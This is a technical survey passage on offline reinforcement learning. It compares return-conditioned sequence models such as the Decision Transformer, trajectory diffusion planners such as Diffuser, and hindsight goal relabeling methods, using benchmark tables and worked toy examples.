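π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s),

where β is the behavior policy, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, point out. This is success conditioning with "the return was exactly g" as the definition of success. Russo's theorem therefore applies, but the cautious improvement it guarantees is in the chance of hitting g, not in the average return.

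The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner and colleagues developed at the same time, is closer to a conventional planner. According to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it learns a joint model of states, actions and rewards and uses beam search to find trajectories with high returns. Beam search extends several partial sequences, keeps the most promising few and repeats. The Trajectory Transformer thus predicts what its actions will lead to and compares the results, while the Decision Transformer needs no prediction of the next state. Searching does not by itself remove the problem of luck, because the sequences include the environment's responses, and a search for high returns can select favorable ones. (Later models generate whole trajectories by diffusion.)

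### Early results

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading offline method, on four Atari games. CQL estimates the values of actions with the Bellman equation and deliberately lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the log. The Decision Transformer scored well above CQL on Breakout (268 against 211, where 100 is a professional player's score) and far below it on Qbert (15 against 104). Their scores on the other two games were close.

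The Decision Transformer had its largest advantage in Key-to-Door, where the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, it succeeded 95% of the time, while CQL succeeded 13% of the time. Imitating only the successful episodes also achieved a 95% success rate.

On D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer on nine locomotion logs and 63.9 for CQL, where 100 is an expert's score. They had copied the CQL scores from an earlier paper. When Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, ran CQL themselves on a corrected version of the logs, it came out ahead. Their scores give these averages:

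| Method | Nine locomotion logs | Three logs of random actions |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 80.6 | 10.1 |
| Imitating the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 | 2.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 3.9 |
| Two-layer network with return conditioning | 71.7 | 3.8 |
| Imitating all episodes | 51.9 | 2.9 |

The two-layer network receives only the current state and the desired return, yet it does nearly as well as the transformer. Emmons and colleagues had to tune its size and regularization carefully. Their result suggests that return conditioning matters more than the architecture on these tasks. The second row suggests that much of the benefit of return conditioning comes from ignoring bad episodes.

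Atari is a partial exception. Chen and colleagues trained on only 1% of the available Atari data, and a network that imitated the best 10% of that sample scored just 29 at Breakout. With so little data, the network also learned something useful from the low-scoring episodes. The Decision Transformer did worse without the history, scoring 74 when it received only the latest time step.

### Requested and achieved returns

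Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns followed requested ones closely in several tasks. Emmons and colleagues found an exception when they trained a network on a mix of episodes from a mediocre walking policy and an expert one. The network imitated one group of episodes or the other and could not produce anything in between. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105.

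Requesting a return higher than any in the log is riskier still. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance peaks when the requested return is near the log's maximum and drops sharply above it. Chen and colleagues exceeded the log's best return on some Atari games, but a user cannot know in advance whether this will happen. Emmons and colleagues chose the requested return separately for each task, and they describe how to do this without access to the environment as an open problem.

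### Luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues work out when return conditioning finds the best policy, assuming unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here ε is the largest probability, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response, and α is the smallest share, across starting states, of logged episodes that achieved the requested return. The requested return must also decrease after each step by the reward received. The policy is optimal if the environment is deterministic, the log contains the best possible return, and the user requests exactly that return.

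Two of their one-step examples show how a little randomness can ruin the result. They are easiest to follow with ε = 0.01.

In the first example, a safe action always pays 0.99, while a gamble pays 1 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing. Both actions appear equally often in the log. A model asked for a return of 1 always picks the gamble and earns 0.01 on average. It would have picked the safe action if asked for 0.99.

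In the second example, every payoff is 0 or 1. The good action has a 99% chance of paying 1 but makes up only 1% of the logged actions. The bad action has a 1% chance of paying 1 and makes up the other 99%. Each action therefore produced half of the logged payoffs of 1, so a model asked for a payoff of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, the highest average it can get from any request.

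Repeated conditioning helps only in the second example, where another round raises the good action's probability from 50% to 99%. In the first example, the safe action's probability falls to zero after one round, and conditioning on a payoff of 1 again never raises it. The convergence proofs for repeated success conditioning don't cover this case because a payoff of exactly 1 is a poor proxy for a high average payoff. Štrupl and colleagues, who proved that reward-weighted regression converges, also showed that upside-down reinforcement learning can diverge in stochastic environments.

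Paster and colleagues confirmed the problem in trained networks. In the gambling environment from the previous section, where the safe action always pays 1, the Decision Transformer averaged at most −0.02, whatever return they requested. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with twenty times as much data (5 million frames). They point out that Atari and the D4RL locomotion tasks are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the weakness.

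### Rare returns and unjoined trajectories

Determinism doesn't guarantee success with a realistic amount of data. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first move leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, the right action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the behavior policy took it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, the right action gives 0.5, and the behavior policy took it half the time. A return of k requires k right actions on the better branch, which has probability of about 0.1ᵏ, and 2k on the worse branch, which has probability of about 0.25ᵏ. Any return that both branches can produce is therefore more likely on the worse branch.

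The model favors the better branch only if the requested return is above H/2. With 20 steps, at most one logged episode in ten billion has a return that high. Dynamic programming avoids this difficulty because it needs only examples of each step and can add up their rewards.

The ability to combine parts of different episodes is known as trajectory stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the lack of it the central limitation of these models. Suppose the commuter's way to work now crosses a bridge, and her log contains two kinds of mornings:

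- towpath to the bridge, gaining two minutes, then the hill, gaining none;
- back street to the bridge, gaining none, then the embankment, gaining two minutes.

Taking the towpath and then the embankment would gain four minutes. A value-based method finds this plan by working backward. The bridge is worth two minutes because the embankment is available from there, so the towpath is worth 2 + 2 = 4. A return-conditioned model was never trained on a morning with a return of 4. If she requests 2, it reproduces one of the logged mornings. If it starts with the towpath, the two minutes gained there reduce the remaining request at the bridge to 0, and it sends her over the hill.

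Brandfonbrener and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that return conditioning cannot stitch in general, even with infinite data. Emmons and colleagues got good results in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to combine parts of logged routes through a maze, by conditioning on the destination instead of the return. The small network averaged 53.5 with destinations and 25.6 with returns, compared with 19.8 for the Decision Transformer and 50.6 for the best published CQL results. They suggest that the destination's coordinates help the network generalize between nearby places. Conditioning on a destination also requires knowing that the reward depends on reaching a particular place.

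### Conditioning on what the agent controls

ESPER, Paster and colleagues' method of conditioning on group averages, has three stages.

1. One network sorts the logged trajectories into clusters, while a second tries to predict each next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training pushes the first network to make the second one's predictions worse, so that the cluster reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. The clusters must also help predict the agent's actions. Otherwise, putting every trajectory in the same cluster would satisfy the first requirement.
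2. A third network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the log with these averages in place of the actual returns.

For the commuter choosing between the High Street and the level crossing, ideal clusters would group mornings by road, regardless of luck. Every High Street morning would be labeled 1 and every crossing morning 0.6, even when the barrier was up and she had three minutes to spare, so the better road would have the higher label.

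Paster and colleagues tested ESPER in three environments, each with a maximum average return of 1. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of not blocking the rightmost column, and half the logged games come from a player who plays only in that column.

| Environment | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
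| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results over all requests, and Paster and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the problem. They also warn that training can be sensitive to its settings because the first two networks compete, and that the method may fail where the environment is hard to model.

An early draft of Paster and colleagues' theory contained an error, which Yang and colleagues found while developing Dichotomy of Control, a related method that aims to separate what an agent can control from what it cannot. The draft required the cluster to add no information about the next state once the current state and action are known. The guarantee instead requires the cluster to add no information once the whole history is known, and the policy must also use that history. Paster and colleagues report that the simpler version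 still works well in practice.

ESPER brings back part of ordinary value estimation. The average return of a cluster estimates how well the behavior in that cluster performs, just as a value function does for a policy. But ESPER does not compute the value of switching to a better action later, so it cannot stitch. In a deterministic environment, its ideal labels are the original returns, so the commuter would still have no morning labeled 4.

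### Relabeling with learned values

The Q-learning Decision Transformer adds the missing calculation. It estimates values by dynamic programming, then replaces the returns in the log with them. In the bridge example, the towpath's label at the commuter's door would change from 2 to 4, which is the two minutes gained plus the bridge's value of 2. A request for 4 now selects the towpath. Subtracting the two minutes gained leaves a request for 2 at the bridge, which selects the embankment.

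Most of the planning then happens before the sequence model is trained, and the model learns to imitate the logged actions with high estimated values. Errors in those estimates carry over into the training labels. If the value network's estimate for the bridge is too high, the label at the door will be a return that nobody can achieve. Chen and colleagues had suggested that the Decision Transformer could work without CQL's pessimism because it never optimizes against a learned value function, but relabeling removes some of that protection. Other variants leave the returns unchanged and use value estimates to weight better actions more heavily in the training loss.

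### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the setting that should suit return conditioning best, where the whole reward arrives at the end. On nine D4RL datasets altered this way, the Decision Transformer had an average score of 75.4 and CQL 40.8. But a small network that imitated the best 10% of episodes averaged 78.2 and beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time, though some of those wins were smaller than the variation between training runs. On two robot-arm tasks, imitating only the successful episodes gave an average success rate of 89%, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer and 30% for CQL.

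Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when the reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go does little more than mark an episode as good or bad, and filtering does that with less computation. They did not test tasks with frequent rewards. In earlier work they cite, CQL did better than the Decision Transformer on the D4RL logs with frequent rewards but worse on the robot-arm tasks.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a shop that sets prices for perishable stock under random demand. Rawat trained the methods on 500 logged episodes and measured their average returns as percentages of the exact optimum. When a good pricing policy generated the log, a small return-conditioned network reached 97.0%, plain imitation 96.8% and the Decision Transformer 96.3%. CQL and two other cautious value-based methods reached about 92%. The gap between the small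 network and plain imitation is within the margin of error, so return conditioning added little or nothing here. When 90% of the logged prices were chosen at random, both return-conditioned models fell to 86%, while CQL stayed near 92% and plain imitation at 95% or more. Imitation still did well because the most common price in each state was still a good one.

Researchers are still actively studying return conditioning, particularly combined with value estimates. Omori and colleagues cite one such hybrid, the Q-value Regularized Decision Transformer, as consistently beating both plain Decision Transformers and conventional value-based methods on D4RL. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes using return conditioning to learn policies that must respect safety constraints.

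The simpler practice of imitating successes is more widely used. Russo lists language models fine-tuned on their own correct answers, models that learn to use tools from the calls that improved their predictions, and robots trained on episodes that an automatic detector marked as successful. Language models avoid several of the problems described here. Adding a given word to a text always has the same result, a checker can mark each answer right or wrong so nobody has to choose a return to request, and developers can sample new answers from the improved model instead of relying on a fixed log.

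## Trajectory diffusion models that plan by guided sampling

Trajectory diffusion models generate a whole stretch of behavior at once and repeatedly revise all of it, much as image generators refine a picture. They differ in this from a Decision Transformer, which chooses one action at a time and never revises an earlier one.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise, of varying strength, that has been added to examples from the data. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it predicts, usually adding back a little fresh noise each time, until the result resembles the data. The predicted noise can also be used to steer this process because it is a negative multiple of the gradient of the noisy example's log probability, the direction in which that probability increases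 fastest.

### Diffuser

Janner, Du and colleagues applied the method to trajectories in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Their model, Diffuser, represents a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. Diffuser denoises all the columns together, so the end of a plan can influence its beginning.

A user can also fix some entries. To plan a route, the program sets the first state to the current one and the last state to the goal after every denoising step, and the network fills in the rest. This is called inpainting in image editing. As in model predictive control, the agent normally carries out only the first action before planning again.

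In each denoising step, the network adjusts each column using only nearby columns. Many such steps make the whole plan coherent and let Diffuser join parts of different trajectories. After training on straight paths, it generated V-shaped ones that switched direction where two paths crossed. No trip in the commuter's log combined the towpath with the embankment, but a plan that switches routes at the bridge would look normal at every point, so Diffuser could generate it.

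### Steering toward a high return

For tasks with rewards, Janner and colleagues use Levine's optimality variables. The distribution they want to sample from is

target(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(w · return(τ)).

Here p(τ) is the distribution that the diffusion model learned from the log, and w is the guidance weight, which plays the role of 1/α. The prior p(τ) favors actions that the behavior policy took more often, so it is not uniform over actions.

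Nobody can sample from the target exactly, so Diffuser approximates it one denoising step at a time. An ordinary step draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the return is roughly linear near μ, multiplying the Gaussian by the exponentiated return only moves its mean:

new mean = μ + w · Σ · ∇J(μ).

J is a second network, trained to predict the return from a noisy trajectory, and ∇J is its gradient. Each step therefore makes the plan more like the logged trajectories and pushes it toward a higher predicted return.

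Suppose the commuter's departure times average 8:30 with a standard deviation of five minutes, and each minute she leaves earlier adds 1 to her return. The variance is 25, so a weight of 0.1 moves the average departure 2.5 minutes earlier, and a weight of 1 moves it 25 minutes earlier, to 8:05. If the times are Gaussian, she leaves that early, five standard deviations before her average, on about one morning in 3.5 million. A larger weight raises the predicted return but moves the plan further from the logged trips, into a region where neither network had examples to learn from.

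Guidance is exact in this example because the log is Gaussian and the return is linear. In general it is biased, for two reasons. The linear approximation gets worse as the steps get larger. The predictor also estimates the wrong quantity at high noise levels. The exact target requires log E[exp(w · return)], averaged over the finished plans that a noisy array could become, but a network trained to predict returns learns the plain average. Suppose a half-denoised plan has the same odds as the level crossing, so that at w = 1 its exact value is 1.57 and its average return is 0.6. A plan certain to end with a return of 1 should lose to it, since later guided steps can still steer the first plan toward the return of 3, but the predictor prefers the certain one. (Finding the exact steering term is itself an optimal control problem.)

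### Guidance without a separate predictor

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, removed the second network. Their Decision Diffuser receives the trajectory's return y as an extra input during training, with the return sometimes left blank. One network thus learns to predict the noise both with and without knowledge of the return. At run time, the program combines the two predictions:

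noise = noise without y + w · (noise with y − noise without y).

By Bayes' rule, the difference in parentheses corresponds to the gradient of log p(y|τ), which a separate predictor would otherwise supply. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and its nominal target is p(τ) · p(y|τ)ʷ. With a weight of 0, the model imitates the logged trajectories. A weight of 1 gives ordinary return conditioning, and larger weights exaggerate the features that distinguish high-return trajectories from the rest.

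Decision Diffuser generates only states, and a separate inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. Ajay and colleagues chose this design because actions are often discrete or change abruptly, which makes them harder to model by diffusion. (Later systems apply the same idea to generated video.)

The model can also be conditioned on properties other than return. In one example, a robot ends inside a large circle in half the training data and outside a smaller circle with the same center in the other half. Applying both conditions together produces paths that end in the ring between the circles. Ajay and colleagues hypothesize that guidance implicitly performs the dynamic programming needed for trajectory stitching.

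### The first experiments

Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser in mazes, on block stacking and on the D4RL locomotion logs. Their comparisons include two offline value-based methods, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL).

| Task | Diffuser | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, same goal every time | 119.5 | 7.7 | 47.0 |
| Mazes, new goal in each episode | 129.4 | not run | 16.9 |
| Block stacking, three tasks | 54.4 | 8.1 | not run |
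| Locomotion, nine logs | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.0 |

A score of 100 matches a reference expert in the mazes and on locomotion, and means perfect execution in block stacking.

The maze data were recorded from a controller moving between random locations, and the agent receives a reward only at the goal, sometimes hundreds of steps away. Diffuser planned by fixing the start and the goal and inpainting the path between them. This gives it an advantage when the goal is always the same, because the other methods must infer the goal's location from the rewards. The comparison with changing goals is fairer, since Janner and colleagues gave IQL the goal as an input. Model predictive path integral control averaged only 21.5 with changing goals despite using the true dynamics, which shows how hard it is to find a distant goal by trying random variations.

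Janner and colleagues trained one block-stacking model on 10,000 demonstrations and changed only the guidance between tasks. Diffuser scored 58.7 at building any tower, 45.6 at stacking blocks in a given order and 58.9 at rearranging them to match a reference. CQL scored 24.4 on the first task and 0 on the other two. Diffuser had no such advantage on locomotion, where running faster requires little looking ahead.

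### What makes a diffusion planner work

Later studies changed much of Diffuser's original design. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on mazes and a simulated kitchen, then varied one component of the best design at a time. Inferring actions from planned states worked much better than generating states and actions together when the robot had many joints. Planning in jumps of several time steps helped in almost every case. A transformer outperformed Diffuser's convolutional network on eight of nine datasets.

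The most surprising result from Lu and colleagues is that generating many unguided plans and picking the one with the highest predicted return worked best overall, although classifier-free guidance was slightly better in the kitchen. They suggest that selection works when the log contains many near-optimal trajectories, which is true of the maze logs but not the kitchen logs. A simple bound supports this. Choosing the best of N samples can make any kind of plan at most N times as probable as before, so selection cannot find plans that the prior almost never generates. The bound also means that the selected plans stay close to the data.

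The resulting planner, Diffusion Veteran, compares with earlier methods as follows.

| Method | Kitchen | Ant mazes | Simple mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 65.8 | 3.0 | not reported |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

The ant mazes require stitching, so Decision Diffuser's score of 3.0 counts against the hypothesis that guidance performs dynamic programming. Diffusion Q-learning, which generates a single action without planning ahead, comes close to Diffusion Veteran in both kinds of maze and outperforms every diffusion planner on locomotion. The scores somewhat favor Diffusion Veteran, because Lu and colleagues chose its design on the benchmarks in the table and took the other scores from earlier papers, but they found the same patterns on a separate set of robotic-hand tasks.

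### Searching over denoising

Independent samples waste effort because a bad plan does nothing to improve the next one. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, combine diffusion with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on the branches that have given better results. They divide a plan into a few long segments (five segments for 500 states in one experiment) and denoise earlier segments faster than later ones. The search then repeats four steps:

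1. It follows the most promising branch of partly finished plans, with some allowance for branches it has seldom tried.
2. It adds a segment, either with guidance toward the goal or without guidance.
3. It finishes the rest of the plan roughly by skipping most denoising steps, and scores the result.
4. It uses the score to update every segment on that branch.

Unguided segments explore the trajectories that the logged data makes possible, while guided segments exploit those that seem to lead to the goal. Yoon and colleagues report that this method produces better plans than other diffusion methods on long tasks, and that the plans improve further with more computation.

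The extra computation is a serious drawback. For diffusion models in general, *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) calculates that the number of network evaluations in a full tree search over the noise grows with the square of the number of denoising steps. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) claims a hundredfold speedup from searching in parallel over sparser plans. *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025) searches over ways to join shorter plans and can prepare a graph of them in advance, so that some of the computation is done before a decision is needed.

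### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, analyze guidance for models that generate one action at a time. They consider policies of the form

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · f(A(s,a))ʷ,

where the advantage A is the expected return after taking action a and then following π₀, minus the average over the actions of π₀. They prove that if f is never negative and never decreases as the advantage grows, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as that of π₀ for any weight w ≥ 0. Actions with above-average values get at least as much extra weight as the others, so the average value cannot fall. Russo's success conditioning is the case in which f is the probability of success and w = 1.

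A larger weight can replace repeated training when there is only one decision. With Russo's two slot machines, a weight of 230 raises the probability of choosing the better machine to 99%, as do 230 rounds of success conditioning. In longer episodes, the two methods give different results because guidance still scores each action by how π₀ would continue. In the three-round card game, random players win twice as often after opening with a heart as after opening with a diamond, so guidance opens with a diamond with probability 1/(1 + 2ʷ), even though it always plays diamonds afterward.

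| Guidance weight | Opens with a diamond | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| very large | almost never | about 1/2 |

Every positive weight gives a better policy than the original, as the theorem requires, but raising the weight from 1 to 3 makes the policy worse. This happens with exact probabilities, so better networks would not prevent it.

Frans and colleagues tested a weight of 3 on 24 simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a specified goal. The average success rate was higher than for the same kind of model at a weight of 1 on 17 tasks and lower on three. Success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a task in which the robot used camera images to move a cube, though many of the other differences were small. Raising the weight usually helped, but on some tasks performance declined beyond a certain point.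 Frans and colleagues attribute the decline to actions too far from the data.

Another of their experiments suggests that guided samplers do not draw from the distribution in the theorem. In it, they labeled each action 1 if its advantage was at least zero and 0 otherwise. The weight is an exponent on this label, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing, so the weight should have had no effect. Adjusting it still improved performance.

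### Controlling a walking robot

*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) uses a trajectory diffusion model to control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. After each denoising step, the program adjusts the plan toward a higher reward, then changes any entry that violates a constraint, such as a limit on a joint's angle, to the nearest permitted value. It generates several plans this way and uses the one with the highest reward.

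Huang and colleagues could change the robot's behavior by changing the reward, without retraining the model. An energy-saving reward reduced battery use by 20% on a long walk. A reward for standing lower lowered the robot from 25 cm to 18 cm, although the training data contained walking at both heights but no transitions between them. When a swinging weight hit the robot, guidance and constraints raised its rate of moving and staying upright from 60% to 90% in the hardest condition.

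In simulation, one guided plan scored better than the best of 100 unguided plans on four of six objectives, including energy use and balance. This fits Lu and colleagues' hypothesis about selection, because the demonstrations were not optimized for these new objectives.

The flexibility depended on a good prior. A model trained only on demonstrations from a simple simulated environment completed at most 20% of its real-world runs at each of the three speeds tested. After Huang and colleagues ran it in varied simulations and retrained it on the best results, giving more weight to higher returns, it completed every run.

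### Ways the plans fail

Diffuser was slow from the start because it needs 20 to 100 network evaluations for a single plan. Janner and colleagues found that starting from the previous plan let them use a tenth of the usual steps with little loss. The Go2 robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' planner had a latency of 198 milliseconds, and the robot could not walk reliably with it. They reduced the latency to 21 milliseconds by reusing earlier computation and by planning while the robot carried out buffered actions.

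Plans can also be physically impossible. Guidance, inpainting and constraints change the planned states directly, and nothing guarantees that the planned actions would produce those states. If the commuter fixes "at home" and "on the platform" too few columns apart, the network may fill the gap with a jump. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024) reduces such errors by limiting the guidance weight and weakening guidance in the later denoising steps.

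Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser partly because conventional planners exploit errors in learned dynamics models, but a guided sampler can instead exploit errors in the return predictor. Frans and colleagues warn that following a predictor's gradient can act like an adversarial attack on it, particularly for actions outside the data. Classifier-free guidance avoids this gradient, though a large guidance weight can still push a plan beyond the data. The right guidance strength also varies by task. Janner and colleagues used a scale of 0.1 for most tasks but had to reduce it to 0.0001 for one of the locomotion datasets.

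Janner and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible result. When that is false, the target distribution has the optimistic dynamics described earlier, because it reweights whole trajectories. The plans then rely on luck, and a better predictor would not fix them. In the commuter's array, the position of the crossing barrier is just another entry, so guidance can raise the barrier in the plan as easily as it can change her route. Replanning comes too late if she doesn't find out that the barrier is down until she reaches the crossing.

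Selecting among unguided plans has the same flaw if the score depends on the planned states. Suppose the commuter takes each road half the time, so 10% of sampled mornings show her at the crossing with the barrier up. The chance that at least one of 50 samples shows this is 99.5%, so she would choose the crossing almost every morning and average about 0.6 minutes to spare instead of 1. As with the Decision Transformer, the problem is hard to see on nearly deterministic benchmarks.

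### What is left of the split

Diffuser's prior predicts what the people or programs in the log would do and what would follow. Its unguided samples are forecasts of that behavior, but nearly the same program produces plans when guidance is added. Only the guidance term specifies the goal, and the block-stacking and Go2 experiments show that users can replace this term without retraining the prior. Decision Diffuser is less flexible because users can combine the conditions it learned, but a new kind of goal requires new labels and more training.

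This separation differs from the usual one between a world model and a planner, because the prior contains both the π factors and the p factors of a trajectory's probability. In principle, one could extract the p factors and use them in another planner. Janner and colleagues tried something similar by using Diffuser as the dynamics model for conventional trajectory optimizers, but the combination performed no better than random. This is probably because those optimizers try action sequences unlike any in the log, and the network had never learned their consequences.

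Some newer systems again model the dynamics separately from the policy. *DynaGuide* (2025) leaves a trained diffusion policy unchanged and adds a dynamics model that predicts where its actions will lead. It compares the prediction with images of desired and undesired outcomes, and uses the gradient to adjust the actions. *ReGuide* (2026) trains a similar dynamics model on both successful and failed runs, so the model also learns what happens when actions go wrong. In both systems, the policy supplies plausible actions and the user can still change the goal at run time.

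## Learning to reach goals by relabeling the past and inferring actions

When a robot misses its goal, the episode still shows one way to reach the state where it ended up. Hindsight relabeling replaces the original goal with a state the robot did reach, then trains on the episode as a success. Some methods use the relabeled episodes to learn values, and others only imitate them. Imitation over a single step gives an inverse dynamics model, which can turn a forecast of future states into actions.

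### Two ways to use a missed goal

Consider a robot on a grid of six squares.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

In the first episode, a user tells the robot to go from A to C, but it moves down to D, right to E and right to F. In the second, the user tells it to go from E to D, but it moves up to B, right to C and down to F. Both episodes fail, so a learner that checks only whether the robot reached its assigned goal gets the same feedback for every move.

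Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the original records and adds copies in which the goal is replaced with one that was achieved. A move earns 0 if it reaches the goal and −1 otherwise. Q-learning then sets the value of each move to its reward plus the value of the best known move from the next square. When F is the goal, the robot moves right from E because that move is worth 0. Moving up is worth −2, because the robot would then need two more moves to reach F.

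HER can also solve the task that the robot failed in the first episode. The second episode shows that moving right from B reaches C, so that move is worth 0 and moving up from E is worth −1. The original record of the first episode, which still has C as its goal, links A to D and D to E. Moving right from D is therefore worth −2 and moving down from A is worth −3. The robot can now get from A to C in four moves by joining the first two moves of the first episode to the first two moves of the second. (Two moves would be enough, but it has never tried moving right from A.)

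Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), from Ghosh and colleagues, trains a network to predict each move from the robot's current square and a square it visited later in the same episode. It learns no values. Each move is paired with every square visited after it, so a three-move episode yields six examples. With the robot at E and F as its goal, the robot moves right in one example and up in another. The trained policy chooses each half the time and needs two moves on average instead of one. No example covers a robot at A with C as its goal. A neural network would still output a move by generalizing from similar cases, but no episode in the log supports that move.

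GCSL is popular despite these weaknesses because ordinary supervised learning is stable and simple to implement, and it needs no reward function.

### What the imitator learns

With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the imitator's policy:

π(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s) × p(g reached | s,a).

Here β is the behavior policy, averaged over the goals the agent was pursuing when it produced the log. The second factor is the probability that the agent later reaches g if it takes action a in state s and then continues as in the log. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this factor is a Q-function for a reward given on reaching g. The imitator therefore uses values without estimating them explicitly. These values describe how well the behavior policy would do from there, whereas Q-learning estimates how well the best continuation would do.

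On the grid, the log contains both moves from E equally often, and both led to F, so the formula gives each a probability of 50%. Relabeling usually gives more weight to states that the agent reached soon after a move. If the weight of a later state falls by 10% per step, moving right has a weight of 1 and the other move has a weight of 0.81, so the probability of moving right rises only to 55%.

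This is success conditioning, where success means reaching g. Russo's guarantee therefore applies, and the new policy reaches g at least as often as β does. However, β includes actions the agent took for other goals, so the agent's existing policy for g may already be better than β.

### How imitating successes can make a policy worse

In a simplified version of an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, a robot throws a ball at a red bin or a green bin. An overarm throw lands in the red bin 70% of the time and in the green bin 30%. An underarm throw lands in the green bin 40% of the time and otherwise misses both. The robot starts with the best policy for each goal, throwing overarm at the red bin and underarm at the green one.

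Suppose it makes ten throws at each bin. Seven balls land in the green bin, four from underarm throws and three from overarm throws meant for the red bin. Relabeling counts all seven as successes for the green bin, so the imitator learns to throw underarm only four times in seven. Its success rate at the green bin falls from 40% to about 36%, and more rounds lower it further.

| Rounds of relabeling and imitation | Throws underarm at the green bin | Hits the green bin |
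|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| many | almost never | about 30% |

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the loss by splitting each round into two steps. The first averages the policies for all the goals, and the second reweights the average by the chance of reaching the goal in question. In the example, the averaged policy throws each way half the time and hits the green bin 35% of the time, five percentage points less than before. Reweighting raises this to 35.7%, as guaranteed, but that recovers only part of the loss. A larger network or more data would not help because the percentages are exact. In another of their examples, with two goals and a continuous range of actions, one round lowers the reward by about 13%.

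Averaging across goals does the most harm when different goals require different actions in the same states. It has no effect if the agent visits separate states for each goal, and it can help when the goals call for similar actions, because pooling the data makes the estimates more precise. The problem does not arise if the agent pursues only one goal while collecting data.

To correct the problem for many goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second imitator that ignores the goal and so learns the averaged policy. Dividing the first imitator's probabilities by the second's cancels β and leaves the chance of reaching the goal. They then multiply this ratio by the old policy for the same goal:

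new π(a|s,g) ∝ old π(a|s,g) × imitator(a|s,g) / average(a|s).

For the green bin, the ratio is 0.57/0.5 = 1.14 for an underarm throw and 0.43/0.5 = 0.86 for an overarm one. The old policy never throws overarm at the green bin, so the new one doesn't either, and its success rate stays at 40%. A robot that started by throwing each way half the time would throw underarm 57% of the time after one round and 64% after two.

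The proof that this method converges to a near-optimal policy also requires discarding relabeled episodes if the policies for the old and new goals would have produced them with very different probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues left out this step in their main experiments. The corrected method's median improvement was only 3% on the standard GCSL benchmark, but it was 149% when they skewed the tasks toward certain actions and 62% when they skewed them toward certain goals. They suggest that the original benchmark may be accidentally easy because its data are close to uniform.

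### Relabeling as inference about the goal

Planning as inference starts with a goal and infers a trajectory. Relabeling starts with a trajectory and infers a goal. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, prove that maximum entropy reinforcement learning and the best possible relabeling minimize the same KL divergence, one by changing the trajectories and the other by changing the task labels. The best relabeling rule is

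p(task | τ) ∝ p(task) · exp(return of τ on the task − log Z of the task),

where log Z is the soft value of the task, which is high for tasks on which large returns are easy to get. The same formula gives the posterior in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior. Ordinary goal relabeling is a special case in which ending anywhere except the goal has a reward of minus infinity.

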